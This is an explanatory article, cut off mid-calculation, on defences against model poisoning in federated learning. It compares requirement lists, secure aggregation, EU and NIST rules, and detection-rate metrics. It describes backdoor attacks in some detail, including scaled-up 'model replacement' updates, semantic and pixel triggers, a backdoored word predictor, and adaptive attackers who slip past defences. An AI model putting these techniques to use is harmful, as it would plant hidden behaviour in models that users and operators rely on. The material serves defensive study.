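# Requirements for defences against model poisoning in federated learning: detection rate, privacy preservation and deployability

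## Federated learning, backdoors and secure aggregation

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with the many parties who own it. A central server sends the current model to some of these parties, each improves it on its own data, and the server combines the improvements into a new shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the term and the standard algorithm at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, because what people type is excellent training data for a model that predicts the next word, but people may not want to upload it. Google has since used the method for its Android keyboard, Gboard, and Apple has used it for speech recognition in Siri. Hospitals have trained on medical records this way and banks on fraud data, according to Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026)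 in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*.

The participating parties are called clients, and the change a client proposes to the model is called its update. The server has no access to the clients' data, so it cannot directly check whether a client trained on real examples or doctored ones, or whether it trained at all. In model poisoning, an attacker submits a manipulated update to change the shared model. The attacker can use this to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that makes the model produce an output of the attacker's choosing on certain inputs and behave normally on all others.

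A defence has to stop this without exposing the clients' data, and it has to be practical for a phone network or a group of hospitals to run. These demands conflict. The obvious way to catch a bad update is to inspect it, which can reveal a good deal about the data used to compute it.

### One round of federated averaging

Training proceeds in rounds, which *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) divides into five steps. The server selects some eligible clients, for example phones that are idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi. The selected clients download the current global model, and each trains it on local data. The server then collects an aggregate of the updates, often without waiting for the slowest clients, and applies it to the global model.

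Federated averaging, the algorithm of McMahan and colleagues, supplies the arithmetic. Client $k$ starts from the global model $w_t$, makes one or more training passes over its own $n_k$ examples, and ends up with a local model $w^k_{t+1}$. Its update is the difference between the two. The server adds a weighted average of the updates to the global model:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\bigl(w^k_{t+1} - w_t\bigr)$$

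Here $S_t$ is the set of selected clients and $n$ is the number of examples they hold between them. (The original algorithm averages the local models themselves. The weights add up to one, so the result is the same.)

A real model has millions of parameters, but the server treats them all alike, so a single one will do for an example. Say it stands at 1.00, and three clients reply:

| Client | Examples | Weight | Update | Contribution to the average |
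|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.1 | +0.40 | +0.04 |
| B | 300 | 0.3 | +0.20 | +0.06 |
| C | 600 | 0.6 | −0.10 | −0.06 |

The contributions add up to +0.04, and the parameter moves to 1.04.

The updates from clients A and C point in opposite directions here, which can happen even when both clients are honest. One person's phone holds that person's messages and photographs, which are not a fair sample of everybody's. Such data is called non-IID, meaning that it is not "independent and identically distributed". Data would be IID if somebody had shuffled all the examples and dealt them out to the clients at random. McMahan and colleagues note that, without that shuffle, the error measured on one client's data can be an arbitrarily bad guide to the error on everyone's. This makes defence harder, because an honest client with unusual data sends an unusual update.

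### Why one enlarged update can survive the average

Now suppose client A is malicious and has trained a backdoored model in which the parameter is 1.50. If A sends the unscaled difference, +0.50, its weight of 0.1 reduces the contribution to +0.05. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) found in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* that such attacks mostly fail, because averaging cancels most of the poisoned contribution and the rest soon disappears from the global model.

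Bagdasaryan and colleagues get round this by scaling up the update. A knows that the average will divide its update by ten, so it first multiplies the update by ten and sends +5.00, which contributes +0.50 to the average. B and C contribute +0.06 and −0.06, which cancel, so the parameter becomes 1.50, the value A wanted. The same thing happens to every other parameter, so A has in effect replaced the global model with its own. They call this model replacement.

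As training converges, honest updates increasingly offset one another, though less neatly than B and C do in the example, so the attack works best late in training. The multiplier depends on how the server averages; it was 100 in both of the paper's main experiments. An attacker who does not know the right value can raise it from round to round and check whether the backdoor works.

One of those experiments used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, divided among 100 simulated clients, and the server picked ten of them per round. The attacker wanted the model to label certain cars as birds: green cars, cars with racing stripes, or cars in front of a vertically striped wall. A single malicious client, selected in a single round, raised the share of these pictures labelled "bird" to almost 100%. The share then declined gradually, and accuracy on the main task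 did not suffer. In longer attacks, an attacker who controlled 1% of the clients and used model replacement did as well as one who controlled 20% and only poisoned training data.

The set-up favours the attack somewhat. The researchers held back only three pictures per backdoor for testing and made 1,000 test images from them by rotating and cropping, so the "almost 100%" figure applies to a very narrow range of scenes. They also arranged the data so that no honest client had any pictures with the backdoor feature. They report that when honest clients do have similar pictures, the attack still succeeds but the model loses the backdoor faster.

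If the server can see individual updates, it should easily detect one that is a hundred times the usual size. Bagdasaryan and colleagues anticipated this and added a penalty to the attacker's training for deviating from what the server would accept as normal. An attacker who knows the defence and adjusts to it is called an adaptive attacker.

### Main task accuracy and backdoor accuracy

Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works. Möllering (2019), in *Thwarting Semantic Backdoor Attacks in Privacy Preserving Federated Learning*, a master's thesis, gives formal versions of both. Main task accuracy is the share of ordinary test examples that the model $f$ gets right:

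$$\text{acc}(f) = \frac{|\{(x,y) \in D_{\text{test}} : f(x) = y\}|}{|D_{\text{test}}|}$$

Backdoor accuracy is the share of the attacker's chosen inputs $X^*$ to which the model gives the attacker's target label $y_t$:

$$\text{acc}_{\text{bd}}(f) = \frac{|\{x \in X^* : f(x) = y_t\}|}{|X^*|}$$

If a model classifies 9,200 of 10,000 test images correctly, its main task accuracy is 92%. If it classifies 970 of the attacker's 1,000 car pictures as birds, its backdoor accuracy is 97%. Backdoor accuracy measures misclassifications, and many papers call it "attack success rate" instead.

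Backdoor accuracy can be above zero even when an attack fails completely. In one of Bagdasaryan and colleagues' tests, a failed data-poisoning attack still scored 10%, because a tenth of the images were birds, the label the backdoor was meant to produce. A defence that reduces backdoor accuracy to 10% in such a test has no further improvement to make.

A backdoor barely changes main task accuracy. CIFAR-10, for example, contains twelve images of cars in front of striped walls. If all twelve were in a test set of 10,000 images and the model misclassified every one, accuracy would drop by 0.12 percentage points, too little to notice among the normal fluctuations during training.

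### Kinds of poisoning

In untargeted poisoning, the attacker tries to make the model perform badly in general or keep it from converging. Either effect is visible in main task accuracy.

Label flipping is more specific, but the term is used in two senses. Möllering uses it for an outcome in which the model misclassifies an entire class, for example every handwritten 7 as a 1. With ten classes of equal size, this lowers main task accuracy by up to ten percentage points, so a simple accuracy check can detect it. *GShield* (2025) uses the term for the technique of changing labels in the attacker's own training data, for example from "fish" to "dog". Backdoor attackers commonly change labels too, so a defence that stops label flipping in Möllering's sense may do nothing against backdoors.

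A backdoor affects only selected inputs, and the source of its trigger matters most. In a semantic backdoor, the trigger is a feature that can occur in an ordinary input, like the striped wall, so the attacker does not need to alter the input when the model is in use. Bagdasaryan and colleagues give the example of a car's vision system that reads a certain billboard as a stop sign. Once the backdoor is in the model, every car that runs it will misread every copy of that billboard. They also planted semantic backdoors in text models, training a word predictor to finish "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious".

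In an artificial-trigger backdoor, the attacker adds a trigger, typically a small pattern of pixels, to the input during training and again later to activate the backdoor. (Bagdasaryan and colleagues use the term "pixel-pattern", and Möllering uses "trojaned".) The attacker needs access to the input when the model is used, but the pattern works on any image. Several malicious clients can also each train on one fragment of the pattern. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark of such attacks, lists this variant as stealthier and more persistent than a single shared trigger.

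The boundary between the two is not sharp. *XMAM* (2022) adds a third type, the edge-case backdoor, in which the attacker mislabels inputs that are rare in clients' data. In *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026), the attacker uses an image-editing model to put black sunglasses on people in training photographs. This trigger is artificial, but a real pair of sunglasses could presumably set it off. Defences that search for a small stamped pattern are poorly suited to finding either a striped wall or a pair of glasses.

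### The server that spies, and secure aggregation

In the threat model of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the adversary is a client that controls its own data, its own training and the model update it submits. It can behave well in one round and badly in the next. It cannot alter the averaging rule or other clients' training, or choose when the server selects it.

The other adversary is the server. Updates contain less information than the raw data, but sometimes only slightly less. A keyboard model commonly has, for each vocabulary word, at least one parameter that changes only if the user typed that word. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, point out that anyone who sees such an update can tell which words the user typed from its non-zero entries. They add that the server doesn't need to see individual updates,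 because federated averaging requires only their sum.

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that gives the server the sum of the clients' updates while hiding each individual update. The version that Bonawitz and colleagues built at Google uses random masks that cancel in the sum. Suppose clients A, B and C hold the private values 12, 30 and 7, and all arithmetic wraps around at 100, so that 149 becomes 49 and −4 becomes 96. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number: A and B on 58, A and C on 21, and B and C on 90. One client in each pair adds the number to its value and the other subtracts it.

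| Client | Private value | Masks | Sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | +58 +21 | 91 |
| B | 30 | −58 +90 | 62 |
| C | 7 | −21 −90 | 96 |

The server adds 91, 62 and 96 to get 249 and keeps the last two digits, 49, which is 12 + 30 + 7. The masks cancel because each was added once and subtracted once. Client A's 91 alone is useless to the server, because random masks made every value from 0 to 99 equally likely.

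Phones often lose their connection, though. Suppose C agrees on its masks but drops out before sending anything. The server holds 91 + 62, which wraps to 53, while the true sum for A and B is 42. The difference comes from C's two masks, which now have nothing to cancel them. To prepare for this, every client splits the secret key used to derive its masks into shares and distributes them among the clients at the start. A fixed number of shares (two out of three, say) is enough to rebuild the key, and fewer reveal nothing about it. A and B send the server their shares of C's key, and the server rebuilds the key, recomputes the masks 21 and 90, and subtracts them.

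This repair can expose a client's private value. If C was merely slow, its 96 may arrive just after the server has rebuilt its masks. The server adds 21 and 90 back, gets 207, and reads off C's private 7. A dishonest server could cause this deliberately by declaring C lost. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) prevents this with a second mask that each client chooses alone and also splits into shares. If C's second mask is 40, C sends 36 instead of 96, and a server that has removed the pairwise masks finds 47. For each client, the server may now request either shares of the key, if the client dropped out, or shares of the private mask, if the client's value is in the sum. Honest clients never release both for the same client.

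A server that follows the protocol but snoops on the data it receives can learn no more than this. A server that lies could tell some clients that C has dropped out and others that C is still present, and so collect both kinds of share. To guard against this, the 2017 protocol adds a round in which clients sign the list of survivors and check one another's signatures.

In a real system, each private value is a client's update, clipped and rounded to a long list of whole numbers. Each pair of clients derives a short shared seed from public keys and expands it into a mask of the required length, which avoids exchanging whole masks. A client sends 1.73 times as much data as it would without protection when there are about a thousand clients and a million parameters, and 1.98 times as much when there are 16,000 clients and 17 million parameters.

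No step in the procedure checks the values under the masks. If client A had entered an enlarged, poisoned update, the masks would still have cancelled and the server would have added the update to the sum. Bagdasaryan and colleagues concluded that this ruled out detection altogether, but Möllering's thesis already tried to find a way around the problem.

### Cross-device and cross-silo

How much of this machinery a system needs depends on who the clients are. In cross-device federated learning, they are phones or other small devices. Avent and colleagues give typical figures of a million to ten billion devices in the population and 50 to 5,000 in each round, with 5% or more of those in a round dropping out. A given device will probably take part only once in a training task, and the server cannot address it by an identifier. In cross-silo federated learning, the clients are institutions such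 as hospitals or banks. Huang, Huang and Liu (2022), in *Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, say there are usually no more than a hundred, and *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) allows for as few as two. These clients are almost always online, and each keeps the same identity from round to round.

Hospitals and phones pose different problems for a defence. A server that works with the same eight hospitals every round can compare each one's update with its earlier ones, if privacy rules let it see them. A server that works mostly with new phones has no earlier updates from most of them, and nobody can vouch for a million phones. But one corrupt hospital out of eight contributes an eighth of an equally weighted average, even without scaling up its update.

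Daly and colleagues at Google recently described the cross-device training of a Japanese keyboard model, which ran for 3,000 rounds over 38 days with 6,500 devices per round. Of 35.5 million available devices, 8.5 million contributed, and another 6.5 million received work at least once but never finished it.

Google's new production system does away with on-device training. Phones encrypt their training examples and upload them once, and Google runs the training on its servers inside trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot read and whose code outsiders can verify. Google still calls this federated learning, under a 2024 definition based on clients' control over their data and no longer on where the computation happens. A malicious phone can still upload false examples, but it cannot enlarge a model update because it no longer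 computes one.

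## What defences have been required to achieve

Researchers who propose a defence usually start by stating what it must achieve. They all want it to stop the backdoor and keep the model useful, but they disagree about whether it must also detect the attack and whom it must protect the clients' data from.

### Möllering's eight requirements

In 2019, Möllering drew up eight requirements, two of which concern privacy. P-1 requires all data to stay on the clients' devices, and P-2 requires the server to use the secure aggregation protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues.

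Three requirements concern security. Möllering arrived at them "by denying the adversarial objectives", which means listing what the attacker wants and requiring the opposite:

| Attacker's aim | Requirement for the defence |
|---|---|
| High backdoor accuracy | S-1, weak backdoor: the poisoned model has low backdoor accuracy |
| Honest clients and the server notice nothing | S-2, detectable backdoor: if an aggregated update is poisoned, the defence detects the backdoor |
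| The backdoor lasts | S-3, low durability: the effect of the attack vanishes quickly |
| High main task accuracy | None |

The attacker's last aim, high main task accuracy, has no counterpart because the defender shares it. The attacker wants to hide the attack, since a sudden drop in accuracy would prompt an investigation, and the operator wants a useful model.

The other three requirements concern functionality. The defence should not considerably lower main task accuracy (F-1), add significant computing time (F-2), or significantly increase the number of messages between server and clients (F-3).

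Möllering attaches no numbers to these requirements, so whether a defence meets them depends largely on their wording. The defence in the thesis sends no additional messages, but it makes the existing ones eleven times as large because each client receives the last ten global models along with the new one. This satisfies F-3 as written but hardly meets its intent, and Möllering put the tick for it in brackets.

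The privacy requirements have a different weakness in that they prescribe methods rather than results. Google's new system fails P-1 because the examples leave the phones, no matter how well the trusted execution environments protect them. A defence can also meet both requirements and still leak private information. In Möllering's defence, clients test the global model on their own data and tell the server if the model looks suspicious, and each answer reveals a little about that data.

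### The shorter lists for FLAME and CrowdGuard

In *FLAME*, Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021) set three objectives for a defence. Effectiveness means that the combined model shows no backdoor behaviour. Performance means that the model does not get worse at its ordinary task. Independence means that the defence needs no prior knowledge of the attack method and makes no assumptions about how data is distributed among the clients.

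Each objective beyond effectiveness comes from a criticism of earlier defences. Nguyen and colleagues objected that some defences, which looked for anomalous updates, worked only against particular attacks or with particular data, so they required independence from both. They also required a defence to preserve the model's performance, because others had damaged the model by adding random noise to drown out the backdoor.

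However, a defence can't be completely independent of assumptions about the attack. FLAME assumes that the attacker controls fewer than half of the clients. The taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by the US standards institute NIST (2025) cites a more general result that, without some assumption about the attack, backdoors are indistinguishable from features that occur naturally in the data. For example, a learning algorithm treats a link between striped walls and the label "bird" like any other pattern. This result concerns a defender who can inspect the training data, which a federated server can't do. The third objective therefore makes more sense as a demand for fewer and weaker assumptions.

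Rieger, Krauß and colleagues (2022), in *CrowdGuard*, give three requirements, two of them as equations. R1 is to prevent the backdoor:

$$\forall x \in \mathcal{I}: \quad f(x, G_*) = f(x, G)$$

Here $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of inputs that contain the trigger, $G_*$ is the combined model after an attack, and $G$ is the model that would have resulted without one. R1 requires $G_*$ and $G$ to give the same output on every triggered input, so its standard is a clean model. This allows for the nonzero backdoor accuracy that even a failed attack can produce, whereas "low backdoor accuracy" in S-1 is imprecise.

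Under R2, the defence must not reduce the model's ordinary performance, especially when there is no attack. In that case, the model must give the same output as plain federated averaging on every input. Taken literally, this rules out any defence that adds noise in every round or wrongly rejects even one honest update, because either changes the average.

R3 protects the clients' privacy. No party, including the server and the other clients, may be able to run inference attacks, which extract information about the training data from a client's model. A designer may meet R3 with cryptography or protected hardware, whereas P-2 prescribes a protocol.

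| | Möllering's thesis | FLAME | CrowdGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the backdoor | S-1 and S-3: weak and short-lived | Effectiveness: no backdoor behaviour | R1: same outputs on triggered inputs as without an attack |
| Notice the attack | S-2 | Not required | Not required |
| Keep the model useful | F-1 | Performance | R2 |
| Privacy against the server | P-1 and P-2 | Not an objective; a separate extension | R3 |
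| Privacy against other clients | Not required | Not required | R3 |
| Low computing and communication cost | F-2 and F-3 | Not required | Not required |
| Work with any distribution of data | Not required | Independence | Not required; named as a challenge |
| Withstand adaptive attackers | Left to future work | Partly, under independence; also in the threat model | In the threat model only |
| Limit false positives | No limit | No limit | Implied by R2, but only when there is no attack |
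| Withstand false votes by clients | Not required | Does not arise | Not required; handled in the design |
| Identify the malicious client | Not required | Not required | Not required |

The agreement between the columns is weaker evidence than it looks, because Möllering is also one of FLAME's authors and three of FLAME's authors went on to write *CrowdGuard*. Each list also introduces a particular defence, and its requirements suit that defence. CrowdGuard sends clients' models to other clients for inspection, so its designers had to consider what those clients might learn. FLAME's basic version has the server examine individual updates, and Nguyen and colleagues call privacy against the server "an orthogonal aspect".

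### What the lists leave out

None of the lists states a limit on the share of honest updates that a defence may reject, although the accuracy requirements rule out blocking backdoors by rejecting every update. Möllering evidently had some limit in mind, since the thesis dismisses one technique with a false positive rate of 80% as "not acceptable". R2 implies a limit of zero in rounds without an attack, but implies none for rounds with an attack.

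Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for such a limit. Suppose eight hospitals train a model together and one specialises in a rare disease. Its updates look unusual, so the defence keeps rejecting them. If the test set consists mostly of common cases, main task accuracy hardly changes and the defence passes F-1, even though the model has learned nothing from that hospital.

Adaptive attackers are another gap in these requirements. Möllering assumed a static attacker and left open whether an adaptive one could get around the defence. Nguyen and colleagues and Rieger and colleagues both assume an attacker who knows the defence, but they say so in their threat models, which describe what the attacker can do. Someone who only checks whether a defence "meets R1" could easily miss this assumption. It matters because Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues concluded in their survey, *Backdoor Attacks and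 Defenses in Federated Learning* (2023), that existing defences mostly stop known attacks and that an attacker who is aware of the defences can circumvent them.

Only CrowdGuard's list of requirements covers privacy against other clients. This matters most when a defence shows clients something they would not otherwise see. Möllering's scheme gives them only global models, which they would also receive in ordinary federated learning. CrowdGuard gives them one another's local models, but keeps these inside protected hardware so that the owner of the receiving machine cannot read them. Rieger and colleagues also warn that a dishonest server could send fake validation requests and infer information about a client's data from the answers. R3 does not cover attacks that extract information from the combined model.

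Letting clients vote on updates also gives malicious clients a vote. In Möllering's experiments, three votes were enough to reject an update. If an attacker controls 10 of 100 clients and the server picks ten at random each round, three or more malicious clients will be picked in about 6% of rounds, and they can have the update rejected in each of those rounds even if it is clean. A higher threshold makes this harder but makes it easier for malicious clients to protect a poisoned update. Rieger and colleagues give the example of a simple majority vote in which 49% of clients are malicious and approve every poisoned model, so one mistaken vote by an honest client can be enough to let such a model through. They designed a more elaborate way of counting votes to deal with this, but did not make resistance to false votes a requirement.

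Finally, no list requires the defence to identify the malicious clients. A defence satisfies S-2 if the server can detect that an aggregated update contains poison, but under secure aggregation the server can't determine from the sum alone which client was responsible. A consortium of eight hospitals could discard the round and investigate. Google's Japanese keyboard model was trained with 6,500 phones per round. If one in a thousand phones were malicious, more than 99% of such rounds would contain at least one, and a server that detected every attack but could only discard whole rounds would discard almost all of its training.

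### Detection, or a backdoor too weak to matter

Möllering's thesis lists S-1, S-2 and S-3 as separate requirements, which suggests that a defence has to meet all three. But Möllering judges the finished defence by a different standard, under which a successful defence should either detect any poisoning attempt or at least keep backdoor accuracy and durability low.

A little logic shows how far apart these standards are. Let $W$ mean that the backdoor works, $H$ that it stays hidden, and $L$ that it lasts. The attacker wants all three, and the opposite of getting all three is missing at least one:

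$$\neg(W \land H \land L) = \neg W \lor \neg H \lor \neg L$$

The list of requirements obliges the defender to prevent all three of the attacker's aims, $W$, $H$ and $L$. The later standard is met if the defender prevents $H$, or prevents both $W$ and $L$.

The later standard is more sensible because S-1 and S-2 conflict. A weaker backdoor leaves less to find in the combined model. Möllering saw this with one detection technique, which compares how a network responds internally to different images. In the model with the weakest backdoor, the responses to the striped-wall pictures did not stand out from the others. A defence that removed every trace of a backdoor from the combined model would leave nothing for such a test to detect, so it would fail S-2.

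It also makes sense to require defences to keep backdoors both weak and short-lived. If an attacker inserts a backdoor in the last round before release, no honest updates follow to remove it, so even one that would normally fade quickly remains in the released model. A weak backdoor that works on one input in twenty may still be useful if it lasts and the attacker can keep trying.

But the either-or standard also passes a defence that it shouldn't. Suppose a monitor correctly raises an alarm in round 800, but the server has already applied the update and nobody acts on the alarm. The defence passes because it detected the attack, even though every client that downloads the model receives the backdoor. It would fail under FLAME's effectiveness objective or CrowdGuard's R1. Möllering's own design avoids this problem by rejecting an update when enough clients object, but S-2 does not require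 rejection.

Detection speed also matters. The server loses one round if clients object to a new global model before they train on it, but if nobody discovers the backdoor until fifty rounds later, the server may have to restore a copy saved before the attack and repeat all the training since. At the average pace of the Japanese keyboard model, repeating fifty rounds would take about 15 hours.

In the opposite case, the defence removes the backdoor without anyone noticing it. FLAME accepts this outcome by design. Nguyen and colleagues argue that no defence can guarantee to find every poisoned update, because the attacker controls both the direction and the size of an update and can make it resemble an honest one as closely as necessary. FLAME therefore tries to remove the updates that would do the most damage, then clips the rest and adds noise to make them harmless. If this works, FLAME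 protects users from the backdoor but still fails S-2.

An attacker who goes unnoticed can adjust the attack and try again without risking exclusion. Identifying a malicious phone is of limited use, since the server will rarely select it again. Detection matters more in the group of eight hospitals, where an unnoticed attack means that one partner has a compromised computer or a dishonest employee, and that the same partner will take part in the next round.

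### Preventing, detecting, diluting and recovering

Dividing "defending against a backdoor" into four goals makes these cases easier to distinguish, because a method can achieve one goal and miss the others.

Prevention keeps the poisoned update out of the global model, either by having the server reject it or by making it impossible to produce. Möllering sketches a system that takes the second approach, in which each client trains inside a trusted execution environment that runs only code the server has approved. The client also commits to its data at the start with a hash, a digital fingerprint that no longer matches if the data changes. Like Google's system, this stops a malicious client from enlarging its update but not from supplying doctored data.

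Detection alone does not change the model. A defence may detect only that a round contained poison, or it may also identify which update contained it or which client sent it. Requirements rarely specify which of these is needed, although the server must at least identify the poisoned update before it can remove it and keep the honest ones.

Dilution lets the poisoned update in but reduces its effect until the backdoor no longer works. Rieger and colleagues call this "influence reduction" and contrast it with detecting and filtering. Dilution doesn't depend on telling honest and malicious clients apart, which is an advantage when honest clients differ a lot. But noise strong enough to suppress a backdoor can also suppress honest clients' contributions. NIST says that clipping and differential privacy, a formal privacy guarantee that uses added noise, can mitigate model poisoning "to some extent",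 but that they usually lower accuracy and do not stop it completely.

Recovery methods are used once a backdoor is in the model. NIST mentions pruning, which removes parts of the network, as well as retraining and fine-tuning. It also describes "poison forensics", which traces a discovered attack back to the malicious training examples. This is difficult in federated learning because the examples are on the clients' devices, and a server that uses secure aggregation has no record of individual updates to search instead.

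Recovery also depends on someone noticing the problem. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline in 2016 after users poisoned it in less than 24 hours. NIST lists the incident among the few documented real-world cases of poisoning. Tay's behaviour was visible on Twitter, but an operator would get no such warning from a model that fails only when a striped wall is in view.

S-3 is a recovery requirement that honest clients may meet without any help from the defence. According to NIST, most backdoors planted through client updates disappear if the compromised clients do not take part regularly, though they last longer when the attacker places them in the model's least-used parameters. The fading of a backdoor under a defence is therefore weak evidence that the defence works. A fair test would also run the same attack without the defence and compare how long the backdoor lasts in each case.

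*Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) defines robustness as the ability either to remain unaffected by threats or to recover from them automatically while maintaining reliable performance. Treating recovery as equivalent to prevention seems reasonable for a keyboard's text prediction, but for a diagnostic model it matters how many patients received wrong diagnoses before the model recovered. The definition sets no time limit, so a model that takes a year to recover could meet it as well as one that takes an hour.

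The survey by Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues sorts defences by when they act. Those that act before aggregation try to find malicious updates and remove them or reduce their impact. Those that act during aggregation use a combining rule that weakens the backdoor, and those that act after training repair the finished model. These categories roughly match filtering, dilution and recovery, but they leave out a monitor that only raises an alarm. They also have no obvious place for repeating the training with a subset of the clients until the backdoor is gone, which is how Rieger and colleagues expect a server to respond when it notices an attack but doesn't know the source.

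### What EU law and NIST ask for

Some operators will also have to satisfy a regulator. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risks, deals with poisoning in its article on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, which applies to "high-risk" systems. These might include a diagnostic model that several hospitals train together, but are unlikely to include a keyboard's word predictor.

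The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires measures, "where appropriate", to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks including data poisoning, model poisoning and attacks on confidentiality. This is broader than any of the three research lists, none of which requires a response after detection. A provider who lets the server read every update to catch poisoned ones may reduce the risk of poisoning while increasing the risk to confidentiality.

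Article 15's wording fits federated learning badly. It describes model poisoning as manipulation of "pre-trained components used in training", such as a downloaded model that already contains a backdoor, and a client's update is not pre-trained in that sense. A client that mislabels its own examples presumably commits data poisoning, but one that trains normally and then tampers with its update fits neither description well.

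A more general duty in the same paragraph might cover it, since high-risk systems must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their outputs or performance. It is debatable whether a malicious client is such a party, because the operator invited it to take part but did not authorise it to plant a backdoor.

Article 15 does not bind anyone yet, because an amending regulation of July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of older systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030.

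The same regulation allows the Commission to limit Article 15 for Annex I products where existing product law protects people equally well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases. Medical devices are among these products, so hospitals planning a joint diagnostic model cannot yet know how much of Article 15 will apply to it.

The article also contains no thresholds. The European Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, and harmonised standards are supposed to supply technical detail. A provider who follows such a standard is presumed to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and the rest were still in development.

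NIST's document is a taxonomy with no pass or fail criteria, but it helps make requirements more precise. "Resist model poisoning" could refer to attacks that ruin the whole model, which according to NIST usually require control of a large percentage of the clients. It could also refer to a backdoor, which a single client can plant, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed. NIST warns that motivated attackers can design malicious updates to look normal and so get past the aggregation rules meant to exclude them. Like Article 15, the taxonomy sets no maximum for backdoor accuracy or false positives, so operators have to choose their own.

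## Detection rate and what it leaves out

Papers on defences usually report a detection rate, the share of poisoned items that the defence flags. This rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the defence flags clean items, how common attacks are, and what the missed attacks did to the model.

### The basic error rates

Every item that a defence examines is either poisoned or clean, and the defence either flags it or doesn't. That gives four counts:

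| | Poisoned | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | True positives (TP) | False positives (FP) |
| Not flagged | False negatives (FN) | True negatives (TN) |

Three rates follow from them:

$$\text{TPR} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad \text{FPR} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}$$

The detection rate, also called the true positive rate (TPR) or recall, is the share of poisoned updates that a defence flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean updates that it flags, and precision is the share of flagged updates that are poisoned. Suppose a defence examines 1,000 updates, of which 100 are poisoned, and flags 80 of the poisoned ones and 72 of the clean ones. Its TPR is 80%, its FPR is 8%, and its precision is 80/152, or about 53%.

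A defence can reach a high detection rate by flagging almost everything. In one test in *BackFed*, the defence BackdoorIndicator had a recall of 99.3% and a precision of 13.5%. The benchmark calculates both over rounds with at least one malicious client. With 10% of clients malicious and ten clients per round, about 15% of the updates in such rounds should be poisoned, so a defence that flagged every update would have had a recall of 100% and a precision of about 15%.

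*Your Privacy My Cloak* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure that exposes this kind of failure. It reports the retention rate, which is the share of submitted updates that survive a defence's filtering, separately for malicious and honest clients. If a defence removes exactly the updates it flags, the malicious retention rate is one minus the true positive rate, and the honest retention rate is one minus the false positive rate. In the example above, these rates are 20% and 92%.

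The share of malicious updates a defence keeps should be compared with the share of honest updates it keeps. In one test with two malicious clients among 30, a defence called FLShield kept 45% of the malicious updates and 43% of the honest ones, so it wasn't telling them apart, even though it reduced backdoor accuracy from 89% to 23%. Multi-Krum, which discards the updates furthest from the others, did worse than chance in a test with six malicious clients, keeping 98% of the malicious updates and only 42% of the honest ones. The honest clients in these tests added noise to their updates for privacy and the attackers did not, which probably left the attackers' updates closer together.

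### Rounds, updates and clients

A detection rate can refer to rounds, updates or clients. Möllering's defence tests the combined model, so it flags whole rounds. A server that sees individual updates can flag those updates, and it can also flag clients if it keeps a record of which updates each one sent.

The same defence has very different error rates depending on the unit. Take one that flags 80% of poisoned updates and 8% of clean ones, and assume that its errors are independent. There are ten updates per round, and four of them are poisoned when there is an attack:

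| What counts as an alarm | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| An update is flagged | 80% | 8% |
| A round contains at least one flagged update | Over 99% | 57% |
| A client has at least one flagged update in 20 rounds | Almost 100% | 81% |

This defence would remove all four poisoned updates in only 41% of attacked rounds, but its round-level detection rate alone could make it seem almost perfect.

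The harm from a false alarm also depends on the unit being flagged. Wrongly flagging an update discards one client's contribution, while wrongly flagging a round discards the contributions of all clients in it. If the server bans clients at the first alarm, a false alarm also excludes all of an honest client's future contributions. In this example, the server would ban four out of five honest clients within 20 rounds.

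### Rare attacks and repeated attempts

Now suppose a defence flags whole rounds, with a detection rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 8%, and that one round in 100 is poisoned. Out of 10,000 rounds, 100 are poisoned and the defence catches 80 of them. It also flags 8% of the 9,900 clean rounds, which makes 792 false alarms. Only 80 of the 872 alarms, about 9%, are real. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of rounds that are poisoned:

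$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}}$$

If half of all rounds were poisoned, the same defence would have a precision of 91%. It would need a false positive rate of about 0.8% for half of its alarms to be real when one round in 100 is poisoned.

Published tests often make attacks far more common than this. *MARS* (Wan, Ning and colleagues, 2025) put exactly four malicious clients among the 20 in every round. This is a reasonable way to measure a detection rate, but the precision measured in such a test can't be used to predict precision in a system that is rarely attacked.

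Whether a precision of 9% is acceptable depends on what the operator does after an alarm. If the server simply discarded each flagged round and ran another, the 38-day training of Google's Japanese keyboard model would have taken about three and a half days longer, which may be tolerable. If hospital staff have to investigate every alarm, they will find about ten false alarms for each real one and will probably stop taking them seriously.

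An attacker can also try more than once. If each poisoned round has an 80% chance of being caught, independently of the others, the chance of catching all of ten attempts is:

$$0.8^{10} \approx 0.107$$

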